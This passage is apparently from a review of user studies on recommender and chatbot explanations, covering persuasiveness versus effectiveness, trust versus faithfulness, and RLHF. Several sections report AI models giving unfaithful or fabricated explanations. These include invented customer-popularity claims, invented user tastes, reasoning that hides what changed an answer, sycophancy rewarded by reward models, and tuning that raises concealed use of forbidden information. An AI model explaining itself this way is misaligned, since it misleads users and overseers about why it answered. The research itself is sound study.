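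This matters to someone who wants a faithful explanation if the stored fact can differ from the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found signs that it can. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before. In Vaugrante's study, by contrast, the models' self-ratings shifted along with their behaviour after further training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's self-report is still accurate after more training.

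### What a model prefers and where the preference came from

Plunkett's models reported how much weight they gave to attributes such as ceiling height, but nobody asked them how they had acquired those weights. Betley's and Vaugrante's models likewise described their behaviour, but not which training examples had produced it. The hint experiments test whether a model can identify an influence on a single answer, but that influence is in the prompt. The evidence therefore covers what a model favours and why it gave a particular answer, though the results on the second are less encouraging. It doesn't cover what in training made the model favour something.

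That last kind of report is likely to be harder. Many different sets of 50 choices could teach a model the same weights for Macbeth. If two of those sets left the model with exactly the same parameters, it would give the same account of its training after either one, and that account could be correct for only one of them. Real training runs leave somewhat different parameters, but the model would still need to have kept some trace of the examples and be able to report it. A model that had come to favour cats through subliminal learning would have to identify the lists of numbers it was trained on as the cause.

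A chatbot can still give a plausible answer when asked why it likes bullet points. It might say that human annotators preferred them, because it has read about RLHF. That may well be true, but the chatbot could say the same thing if it had picked up the habit from its earlier training on web pages. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model to have the same preference weights, one through example choices and the other through a written description of Macbeth's tastes, and then asking each copy how it learned them.

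## Experiments on whether explanations persuade people or help them judge

Someone choosing a book wants to know whether they will like it, and usually doesn't need to know how the software picked it. If the book is good, the same explanation can be both persuasive and effective. If the book is bad, a persuasive explanation still gets the reader to choose it, while an effective one puts them off. To tell the difference, researchers have to find out what people think of the book later, and in many experiments they don't.

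### Twenty-one ways to recommend a film

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, compared 21 styles of explanation on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They asked 78 users to imagine that the site had suggested a film for a free evening. Each user saw all 21 styles, with the film titles hidden, leaving only the explanation to judge by, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go to the film.

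The highest-scoring explanation, with an average of 5.25, was a bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film, with four and five stars grouped as good and one and two stars as bad. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time scored almost as high. Recommendations with no supporting information scored about 4.5. Some explanations scored lower, including the film's average rating among all users (3.94) and a more complex chart that also plotted how similar each of the other users was (4.36).

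These scores measure only persuasiveness, because the films' titles were hidden and participants couldn't watch them. Herlocker and colleagues therefore also ran a field trial with 210 MovieLens users, who reported back on films they had seen. They found no consistent improvement in people's decisions that they could attribute to the explanations, yet 86% of those who answered the final survey wanted the site to add them. The trial gave no evidence that the most persuasive chart helped people choose better films, but it can't rule out a benefit, because users could ignore the explanations and the researchers had little control over which films they saw.

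### Rating a book before and after

Bilgic and Mooney designed a more direct test for LIBRA, their book recommender. They argued that an explanation should give readers an accurate idea of a book, since a shop that oversells its books will disappoint its customers. Their experiment had three steps:

1. A participant rated some books, and LIBRA recommended a new one.
2. The participant saw three explanations of the recommendation, one at a time and without the book's title or author, and rated the book from 1 to 5 after each.
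3. The participant read the book's page on Amazon and rated it again.

One explanation was the grouped bar chart that had performed best on MovieLens. Another listed the keywords from the book's description that had counted most in its favour. The third was the table of influential books described earlier.

The experiment covered 53 recommendations to 34 people. Participants rated the books 4.49 on average after seeing the chart, but only 3.75 after reading the Amazon pages. The chart had therefore led them to overrate the books by an average of 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.07). When they saw the keywords or the influence table instead, their ratings had an average error of zero.

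The overrating isn't surprising, because a collaborative recommender picks books that similar readers liked, and the chart therefore looks good for almost every book it recommends. The chart is very good at promoting the books but gives readers little help in choosing among them.

### Why an average error of zero is not enough

The average error is the average of each first rating minus the corresponding second rating. It can be zero even if every explanation misleads the reader, because overrating one book cancels out underrating another. Suppose a reader will eventually give three books 4, 3 and 2 stars, and consider three explanations that might accompany them:

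| Explanation | First ratings | Average error | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every book sound average | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | None |
| Makes the worst book sound best | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Makes every book sound one star better | 5, 4, 3 | +1 | 1 |

The last explanation has the largest average error, but it is the only one that would lead the reader to the best book. It could still persuade them to buy a book when they would be happier buying none. An effective explanation therefore needs both a small average error and a high correlation between the first and second ratings.

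The correlation between readers' first and later ratings was −0.02 for the chart. Subtracting 0.74 from each first rating would have removed the average error, but readers still couldn't have used the chart to predict which recommended books they would like. The correlation for the keywords was 0.34, so first ratings based on keywords account for about 12% of the variation in the later ones. The correlation for the influence table was weaker and could have arisen by chance.

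The keywords did best, but the evidence for their advantage is weak. With 53 pairs of ratings, the keywords' correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.56, and the chart's correlation of −0.02 is compatible with a true value from about −0.29 to 0.25. The real uncertainty is probably a little greater, because some people rated more than one recommendation. The evidence that the chart made people overrate books is stronger.

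The second rating, based on a book's Amazon page, is also only a substitute for the rating a person would give after reading the book. The page is written to sell the book and may make it sound better than it is. LIBRA took its keywords from text on Amazon's pages, so the test may have favoured explanations that used those keywords. A reader who liked the word "detective" in the explanation would find more about detectives on the page, whether or not they would have enjoyed the novel.

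Tintarev and Masthoff later used before-and-after ratings in four studies of films and cameras, and in some of the studies people tried the items themselves. Explanations that mentioned the features each person cared about made people's judgments less accurate, although Tintarev and Masthoff had expected them to help. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) notes in its summary of this work that personalizing explanations can still increase satisfaction. A camera shop that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore choose explanations that lead to worse purchases.

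### Asking people how well an explanation works

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much quicker than waiting until they have read a book. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) used this approach to compare all seven of Tintarev and Masthoff's aims. Participants first described the films they liked and disliked. Other people then chose a film for each participant from a set of 20, as if for a friend, and wrote an explanation meant to serve one of the aims. Another group picked the best explanations, and the original participants rated those on all seven aims.

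Participants rated how far the explanation "makes me want to watch this movie" (persuasiveness) and how far it "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie" (effectiveness). The two questions are clearly different, but participants answered both before watching anything.

Ratings for different aims were strongly correlated. Satisfaction correlated with many of the other aims, while scrutability (whether users can correct the system) was more distinct. The aim writers were given strongly affected the ratings, but explanations didn't always score highest on that aim. Someone may write an explanation to help a friend decide, but the friend may find it mainly persuasive or pleasant to read.

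The correlations could mean that a good explanation serves several aims at once, or that participants formed a general impression of each explanation and gave similar answers to every question. These ratings can't show which is true, because they don't measure whether participants judged the films correctly. The readers in Bilgic and Mooney's experiment might well have said that the bar chart helped them decide.

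Balog and Radlinski acknowledge that researchers can measure effectiveness by comparing a person's ratings of a film before and after watching it. They used opinions instead so that they could measure all seven aims in the same way. This makes the aims easier to compare, but it means their effectiveness score measures a kind of plausibility.

People's opinions of an explanation may also reveal little about how it was made. *From latent factors to language* (2025) describes a study in which some people read explanations based on the internal logic of a matrix-based recommender, and others read explanations based only on their viewing history. The statistically significant differences in their ratings were small or negligible.

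### Explanations that mention films people have seen

Language models can now write a different explanation for every viewer. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) tested whether such explanations make people more interested in a film. They preregistered the experiment and analysed responses from 759 people in the United States. Participants marked the films they had already seen, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended others.

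One group saw no explanation, and another saw a generic one that discussed only the recommended film. The third saw a contextualized explanation that linked the recommended film to films they had watched, for example by comparing *Interstellar* with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Participants each rated up to ten recommendations on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Intention to watch | Transparency, trust and scrutability | Effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness |
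|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 4.94 | 5.32 |
| Generic | 4.36 | 4.97 | 5.34 |
| Contextualized | 4.85 | 5.38 | 5.44 |

Mentioning familiar films raised the intention to watch by 0.24 points compared with no explanation. A regression that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person, and for differences such as age and how often people watched films, gave a similar estimate of 0.28 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.53). The effect is therefore probably real but may be very small.

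Generic explanations seemed to make people less interested than no explanation did. The difference was significant in a simple comparison of the ratings but not in the regression, where the estimate was −0.23. This isn't enough to conclude that generic explanations reduce interest, but they clearly did no better than no explanation.

The last column comes closest to measuring effectiveness, but it again shows people's opinions. Participants who saw no explanation still gave an average of 5.32, even though one question asked whether "the text" helped them determine how well they would like the film. Feng and colleagues found in interviews that many people had judged the film and the explanation together. The contextualized explanations raised the average by only 0.12, and the effect was not significant in the regression.

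Feng and colleagues didn't ask whether people later watched the films or enjoyed them, so the higher intention to watch could be good or bad for viewers. An effective explanation should make people more interested in films they will enjoy and less interested in the rest. If the two effects were equal in size, average intention wouldn't change.

One man interviewed had no interest in the films recommended to him, but said, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." If he was right, the explanations had been effective, because they helped him avoid films he wouldn't have enjoyed. Yet his answers would count against the explanations if they were judged by intention to watch.

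Contextualized explanations may also sometimes mislead, because the system knew which films people had seen but not whether they had liked them. Someone who hated *Inception* could still read that *Interstellar* would appeal to them because they had seen *Inception*. Feng and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat a viewing history as a list of preferences, and that people may lose trust in a system that attributes to them tastes they don't have.

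### Steering people towards greener products

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested whether explanations could persuade people to choose more sustainable products without changing the recommendations. They measured both people's choices and their opinions, so the two can be compared.

The 529 participants chose either an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. After stating their preferences, such as a dark roast or a pool, they saw four options that matched their most important preferences equally well. Two had a sustainability feature, either environmentally friendlier packaging for the coffee or an environmental certificate for the hotels. The researchers replaced the brand names with invented ones and left out prices and customer ratings, which could have influenced the choice.

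Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four versions:

- The first mentioned only the person's preferences.
- The second also stated the sustainability feature plainly, for instance that the coffee used recycled packaging.
- The third described the feature's benefits, such as reducing landfill waste.
- The fourth said that other customers had chosen the product for this feature.

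The last three versions also showed a sustainability badge beside the two greener options. The ratings below are on a seven-point scale and are adjusted for differences between participants.

| Version | Chose a greener option | How useful the explanations seemed | Difficulty of choosing | Satisfaction with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | 5.34 | 3.60 | 5.78 |
| Plain statement | 54% | 5.81 | 3.39 | 5.85 |
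| Benefits | 69% | 5.84 | 2.76 | 5.85 |
| Other customers | 67% | 5.74 | 3.20 | 5.82 |

The plain statement made the explanations seem more useful but had no significant effect on what people chose. Describing the benefits improved people's opinion of the explanations by about the same amount, and it also increased the share of greener choices by 18 percentage points. If the study had measured only opinions, the three sustainability versions would have seemed equally effective.

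The odds of a greener choice were 2.4 times as high with the benefits version as with preferences only (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0), and 1.9 times as high with the version about other customers (1.1 to 3.2). The results were similar for coffee and hotels. This is good evidence that wording can change choices. The badge may have contributed, since text without one had much weaker effects in pilot tests, but it can't explain the differences between the last three versions, which all included it.

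It is harder to say whether the explanations helped people choose better. People who care about the environment but overlook packaging may have made choices that fit their values better, while others may have just copied what most people did. Halimeh and colleagues measured environmental values and found that the explanations still had an effect after adjusting for them. This adjustment rules out one source of bias, but it doesn't show whose choices changed. If the explanations helped people act on their values, they should have had the largest effect on people with strong environmental values.

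Satisfaction ratings also can't show whether the explanations persuaded people or helped them judge, because participants gave the ratings immediately after a hypothetical choice, without having tasted the coffee or stayed in the hotel. A lower difficulty rating is ambiguous too. A choice can feel easier because someone understands the options better or because the explanation has given them a reason to stop comparing.

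The version about other customers has a further problem, because the researchers asked Claude for a concrete observation about similar customers but gave it no data on what other customers had done. Claude wrote, for instance, that people browsing similar blends had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging". The researchers checked whether each claim about sustainability matched the product's verified feature, and 99.2% of the explanations passed, but the claim about popularity had no evidence behind it. To use such an explanation honestly, a shop would need sales data, which might show that hardly anyone had bought the coffee for its packaging.

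Halimeh and colleagues note that the same techniques could steer people towards goals that don't serve their interests, and call for systems to disclose when an explanation is meant to persuade. They also point out that nudges often have much smaller effects in large field trials than in academic studies.

### How far the results generalize

The experiments described so far involve films, books, cameras, coffee and hotels. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 124 papers published between 2017 and 2022, which reported 158 user studies. Most of these studies also concerned choices where following a bad recommendation carries little risk, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond to an explanation of medical or financial advice.

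The participants were also unrepresentative. Most were highly educated, the average age in most studies was between 20 and 40, and 44% of those whose country the survey could identify lived in the United States. Children, older people and people from Africa, South America and Eastern Europe were rare. Feng and colleagues' participants were older, with an average age of 53, but all were from the United States.

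Effects may differ between groups of people, but the evidence is too sparse to say how. Only one of the 124 papers repeated an earlier study, an experiment on personality and persuasive explanations. In the repeat, run in India, extraverts responded to the explanations differently than other people did. The original study found no such difference. The two samples also differed in their balance of men and women, so the country may not be the reason for the different results.

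Wardatzky and colleagues couldn't combine the results in a meta-analysis because researchers had evaluated explanations too differently. To assess effectiveness, some studies asked participants how effective an explanation was, while others measured the quality of their decisions. The results from Halimeh and colleagues and from Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that these two measures are not interchangeable. The survey also cites a study of music recommendations in which participants were poor at judging which type of explanation would persuade them most.

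Another limitation is that many of the explanations didn't come from a working recommender. The survey collected 165 results on whether an explanation's effect depended on who was reading it. In 103 of them, the researchers made up the explanations for the experiment or didn't say how they produced them. Experiments with invented explanations can show how people respond to a bar chart or a list of keywords, but a real system may produce worse keywords.

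In *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein surveyed 1,012 papers and observed that researchers who develop explanation methods tend to evaluate them without users, while those who study users often simulate the explanations. Few papers study both how the software produces an explanation and how that explanation affects people. Wardatzky and her colleagues also warn that asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding may give a different result from testing their understanding before and after they read it.

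A study that compares an explanation only with a film's title can't show whether people benefited from the reasons given or just from learning what the film was about. Balog and Radlinski included short film descriptions as a baseline, and according to Wardatzky and colleagues' survey, people often rated these at least as highly as explanations that other people had written for them.

Bilgic and Mooney's exact figures may therefore not apply to other people, products or explanations. But one clear example is enough to support their broader finding that a persuasive explanation can be useless for telling good suggestions from bad ones. How often this happens is still unknown.

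### A before-and-after test for a chatbot's advice

Researchers could use the same design to study a language model's explanation of its advice. Suppose people who sleep badly ask a chatbot for help. It might tell one person to get up at the same time every day and another to stop reading in bed, and explain why each should work. The experiment could have four steps:

1. Collect safe suggestions from the chatbot, including some that are unlikely to help the person who receives them.
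2. Randomly show each participant the suggestion alone, with a short factual description of what it involves, or with the chatbot's explanation of why it should help.
3. Ask how much they expect it to help, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. Have everyone follow the suggestion for two weeks, then rate how much it helped without seeing their first rating.

The suggestions need to vary in quality, because if they were all good, an explanation that makes everything sound good would seem accurate. Everyone needs to try their suggestion, even people put off by the explanation. Otherwise the researchers would have no second rating from those people and couldn't tell whether their doubts were justified.

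The following invented results show why the average first rating isn't enough. Half of the suggestions in each group turn out to help.

| Group | First rating of advice that helped | First rating of advice that didn't | Average first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| With an effective explanation | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

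The persuasive explanation raises expectations by 0.8 points for both good and bad advice. The effective one slightly lowers average expectations compared with no explanation, but helps people tell much more easily which advice is worth following. If an experiment recorded only whether people intended to take the advice, the persuasive explanation would wrongly appear better.

Such an experiment would need more participants than Bilgic and Mooney had. If each person rated one suggestion, researchers would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.34 from one of −0.02. Smaller differences would require many more.

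Advice is also harder to evaluate than a book. Someone who expects to sleep better may report that they did, so a convincing explanation could raise the second rating too. Sleep trackers would provide a check that depends less on people's expectations. For some questions, a person's rating is of little use even after they have followed the advice. A taxpayer may be happy with a deduction for years before an audit shows that it was illegal. In such cases, researchers should compare the first rating with a verified answer instead of a second rating.

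Preference tuning usually has no equivalent of the second rating, because labellers compare two replies before anyone has tried the advice. They may choose a reply because its explanation makes poor advice sound better, and training may then teach the model to write more explanations like it. To find out how often this happens, developers could ask some labellers to choose between two suggestions, try both, and then choose again.

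## Experiments on whether people's trust follows the truth of an explanation

The bar chart in Bilgic and Mooney's study led readers to overrate books, but it showed real ratings. A language model, by contrast, can write an appealing explanation without any information about how a recommender chose an item. If people trust that explanation as much as a faithful one, we can't use their trust to tell which one is faithful.

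Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is acting on the system's output, such as giving a chatbot's answer as one's own. The two often occur together, but someone who distrusts a chatbot may still follow its advice because they have no better source. Reliance is well placed when a person accepts the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance. A person who accepts every answer will do well with a system that is usually right, but won't notice when it is wrong.

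The experiments below on recommenders and medical images vary whether an explanation matches what the software did. Most of the chatbot experiments instead vary whether the answer is right, which is easier to control.

### Explanations with and without the real reason

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a film recommender that follows links in a knowledge graph. The path it takes to a film is the real reason for the recommendation. For example, one path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama", and then to *Dark Water*.

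A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then wrote explanations from 18 different prompts. The prompts varied in whether they included:

- the user's expertise, either an occasional viewer who knows nothing about recommenders or someone who understands them;
- up to 20 films that the user had watched;
- the path, usually with an account of how the recommender works;
- an instruction to make the system more transparent to the user.

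When a prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. Fourteen language models rated explanations from all 18 prompts, and 216 people rated a sample from five of those prompts. Each person rated eight explanations from the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 5 for six qualities, including transparency, persuasiveness and how well they helped the reader understand the recommendation.

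| What the prompt contained | People's average rating | AI judges' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional viewer, transparency instruction | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Occasional viewer, films watched, transparency instruction | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Occasional viewer, films watched | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Films watched | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The real path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations written without information about the user's tastes or how the system worked. They also rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency than when it had not, although neither prompt included any information about the system.

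However, the explanations based on the real path were also the shortest, averaging one sentence and about 28 words. Longer explanations tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.46), and so did explanations that were harder to read. People may therefore have marked down the true explanations for being brief. The correlation isn't enough to show this, because part of it may come from whether the explanations included the real path rather than from their length.

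The AI judges also rated longer explanations that used the path, and scored them only about 0.25 higher than the one-sentence versions. In the sample that people rated, the AI judges scored every kind of explanation without the path at least 0.86 higher than the one-sentence versions. The samples differ, but this suggests that brevity wasn't the only reason the one-sentence versions scored low, at least among AI judges.

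A real path can also be a weak reason to watch a film. Thousands of films are dramas, so a viewer learns little about *Dark Water* by hearing that it shares a genre with *Interstellar*. Viewers who give such an explanation a low rating may be fairly judging how useful it is. To isolate the effect of truth, researchers could give the writer either the real path or a false one and keep the length the same.

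Participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else. Wardatzky and colleagues note that people might spot invented tastes more easily in explanations of recommendations made for them.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the language model that agreed best with people's ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and a rank correlation of 0.409. Larger models tended to agree with people more than smaller ones did. People hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of at most 0.111 among those who saw the same kind of explanation.

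Of the five kinds of explanation, the AI judges and the people gave the same average rank only to the real path, which both placed last. Developers who replace human labellers with AI judges may therefore keep the preference for explanations that sound good over those based on the real reason.

### People who see a faithfulness score

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave people direct evidence of whether an explanation was faithful. Twenty-two computer science students and 22 doctors decided whether to recommend image classifiers to an organisation. One task was to tell two lung conditions apart in chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students didn't. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do.

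Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score, the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation correctly predicted the classifier's output. The score was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. The highlighted area was either the one an expert would look at or an irrelevant one. Han and colleagues invented all the classifiers and explanations, which let them vary the score and the highlighted area separately.

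Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each cell below gives a factor's effect as two average differences in their answers, one at each level of the other factor.

| Participants | Effect of highlighting the relevant area | Effect of a high faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 and 1.11 | 0.82 and 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 and 1.05 | 0.50 and 0.05 |
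| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.80 |

Experts trusted a classifier more when the highlighted area matched what they knew. This effect was significant in all eight comparisons, including four from a third task that both groups had learned. Doctors rated a classifier with a sensible highlight higher even when the explanation had a faithfulness score so low that it was almost worthless as a description of the classifier. One doctor wrote that the highlighted area was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

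Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness instead. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four comparisons was significant, and students looking at X-rays barely responded to either factor.

The researchers gave participants a faithfulness score and taught them how to interpret it, so the result is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Users of real systems get no such score. The experiment suggests that some people will use evidence of faithfulness if they have it, while experts may ignore it when an explanation matches their own knowledge.

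Expertise helps a doctor notice a wrong dose in a chatbot's advice, but it may also make a medically sound reason from the chatbot more convincing, even if that reason had no influence on the advice.

### What explanations do to understanding and trust

An explanation may make people trust a system because they understand it better, or just because they were given one. In the University of Amsterdam dissertation *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) measured understanding and trust separately in experiments on film and news recommenders. The most effective explanations described how the system works in general and gave a reason for the particular suggestion, for instance that the software had compared a film's features with the user's profile and found a 75% fit.

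These combined explanations improved both how well people thought they understood the system and how well they did when tested. The effects on trust were less consistent. In the film experiment, plain-text explanations raised trust modestly, but explanations with illustrations did not.

Eye-tracking showed that people who looked at an explanation for longer understood the system better but didn't trust it more. An exploratory analysis suggested an indirect effect on trust, in which people learned how the system worked, then felt that they understood it, and trusted it more as a result.

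That route leads to well-placed trust only if the system deserves it. The study measured understanding, trust and attitudes towards the system, so a rise in trust can't show whether people became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Wang also found that people who already knew more about AI gained more understanding from the explanations of news recommendations. People with less knowledge generally gained little, although they may need the help most.

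### Relying on a chatbot's right and wrong answers

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, even when no one asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect reliance. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

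| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones.

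Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When there were no sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. A developer who collected only these ratings couldn't tell which explanations supported a false claim.

Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so this benefit may disappear when a chatbot cites irrelevant or invented pages.

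People sometimes noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

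Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they interpreted its responses. Nine thought the responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how the system had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful.

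### Which explanations seem to show how the AI got there

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that current chatbots offer. The participants had a high school education and were in five groups of 25. They judged four right and four wrong answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

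| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

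DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments for each one afterwards. People rated these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though DeepSeek-V3 had played no part in producing it. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering got the lowest rating.

This resembles what Wardatzky and colleagues found, but length is a less likely explanation here because a model's full reasoning tends to be long. People may prefer detailed accounts that are easy to follow, and a raw record of reasoning is often hard to follow. The hint experiments showed that written reasoning can also omit what changed an answer, so the comparison isn't purely between true and false explanations.

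When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, though only half of all the answers were right. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgments were more accurate (67% correct, compared with 56%). Some people may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so the feeling of understanding may not be what persuaded them.

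In a study by Palod and colleagues, people given the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than with no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was 21 points, the same as with arguments for and against an answer. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

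The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% with each of the four kinds of explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of 7 or 8 points could easily be due to chance. Giving people arguments on both sides is promising, but a larger study would have to confirm that it works better than showing the reasoning.

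### The argument that approval selects for convincing explanations

These experiments matter for preference tuning because developers train models on judgments much like the ones above. The concern is that tuning may favour explanations that people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. The argument has four steps:

1. People prefer responses with convincing explanations and can't see whether those explanations are faithful.
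2. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference.
3. Tuning against that reward model makes convincing but unfaithful explanations more common.
4. People then accept more wrong answers.

The ratings in the studies by Wardatzky, Kim and Palod support the claim about people's preferences, but participants in those studies judged one response at a time, while labellers usually compare two. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people trusted responses regardless of the type of explanation when they saw them alone, but trusted responses with false explanations less when they ranked several together. Labellers may therefore catch some false explanations that a user who sees only one response would miss.

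Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning makes a trait more common. As described earlier, the best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. It follows that

change in how common a trait is = covariance(trait, e^(reward/β)) / average of e^(reward/β)

Here "trait" is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and the covariance and average are over the model's responses before tuning. The trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that responses with the trait have a higher average e^(reward/β) than the others.

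Suppose 20% of a model's explanations are polished rationalizations and the rest are plain and faithful. If the reward model scores every rationalization 1 point higher and β is 1, the best solution raises their share to 40%. With a β of 0.5, which lets the model move further from its starting point, the share reaches 65%. If the reward model instead scored rationalizations 1 point lower, their share would fall to 8% with a β of 1.

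The theorem therefore implies that tuning can make explanations more or less faithful, depending on which explanations the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues applied it to sycophancy and found that reward models often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's false belief. Actual training approximates the best solution, so the exact percentages would differ.

### Testing whether tuning makes explanations less faithful

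*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the effect on faithfulness directly. In one task, a language model solved mathematics problems after being given the solution in the prompt and told not to use it. In another, it chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, after being told not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers then swapped the solution for an unrelated one, or replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and checked whether the answer changed.

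They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't disclose that the model had used it. On the mathematics task, a reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solution and lower scores to those that disclosed using it. The argument predicts this, because a reward model is given only the text of a response, not how the language model produced it.

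The researchers then used two reward models to choose the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, and tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations. In each cell, the first figure is for the response the model gives when it picks the most likely word at each step, and the second is for the majority answer among 16 sampled responses.

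| Task | Reward model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with the cause disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Skywork 8B | 24.8 / 27.2 | 25.7 / 34.0 | 22.8 / 31.6 |
| Mathematics | Skywork 27B | 24.8 / 27.2 | 27.2 / 33.9 | 23.6 / 32.5 |
| Pronouns | Skywork 8B | 13.7 / 14.1 | 13.2 / 9.8 | 7.4 / 3.9 |
| Pronouns | Skywork 27B | 13.7 / 14.1 | 20.8 / 25.0 | 12.3 / 11.7 |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons and less common in two. Both decreases were on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, so the choice of reward model can change the direction of the effect, as the theorem implies.

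For the last column, whenever their test showed that the forbidden information had produced the answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response disclosing its use, so the reward model could take it into account. This reduced unfaithful explanations compared with ordinary tuning in all eight comparisons, and in six the rate fell below its starting level. The method requires researchers to know in advance which influence to test for, which they rarely do for an ordinary chatbot reply.

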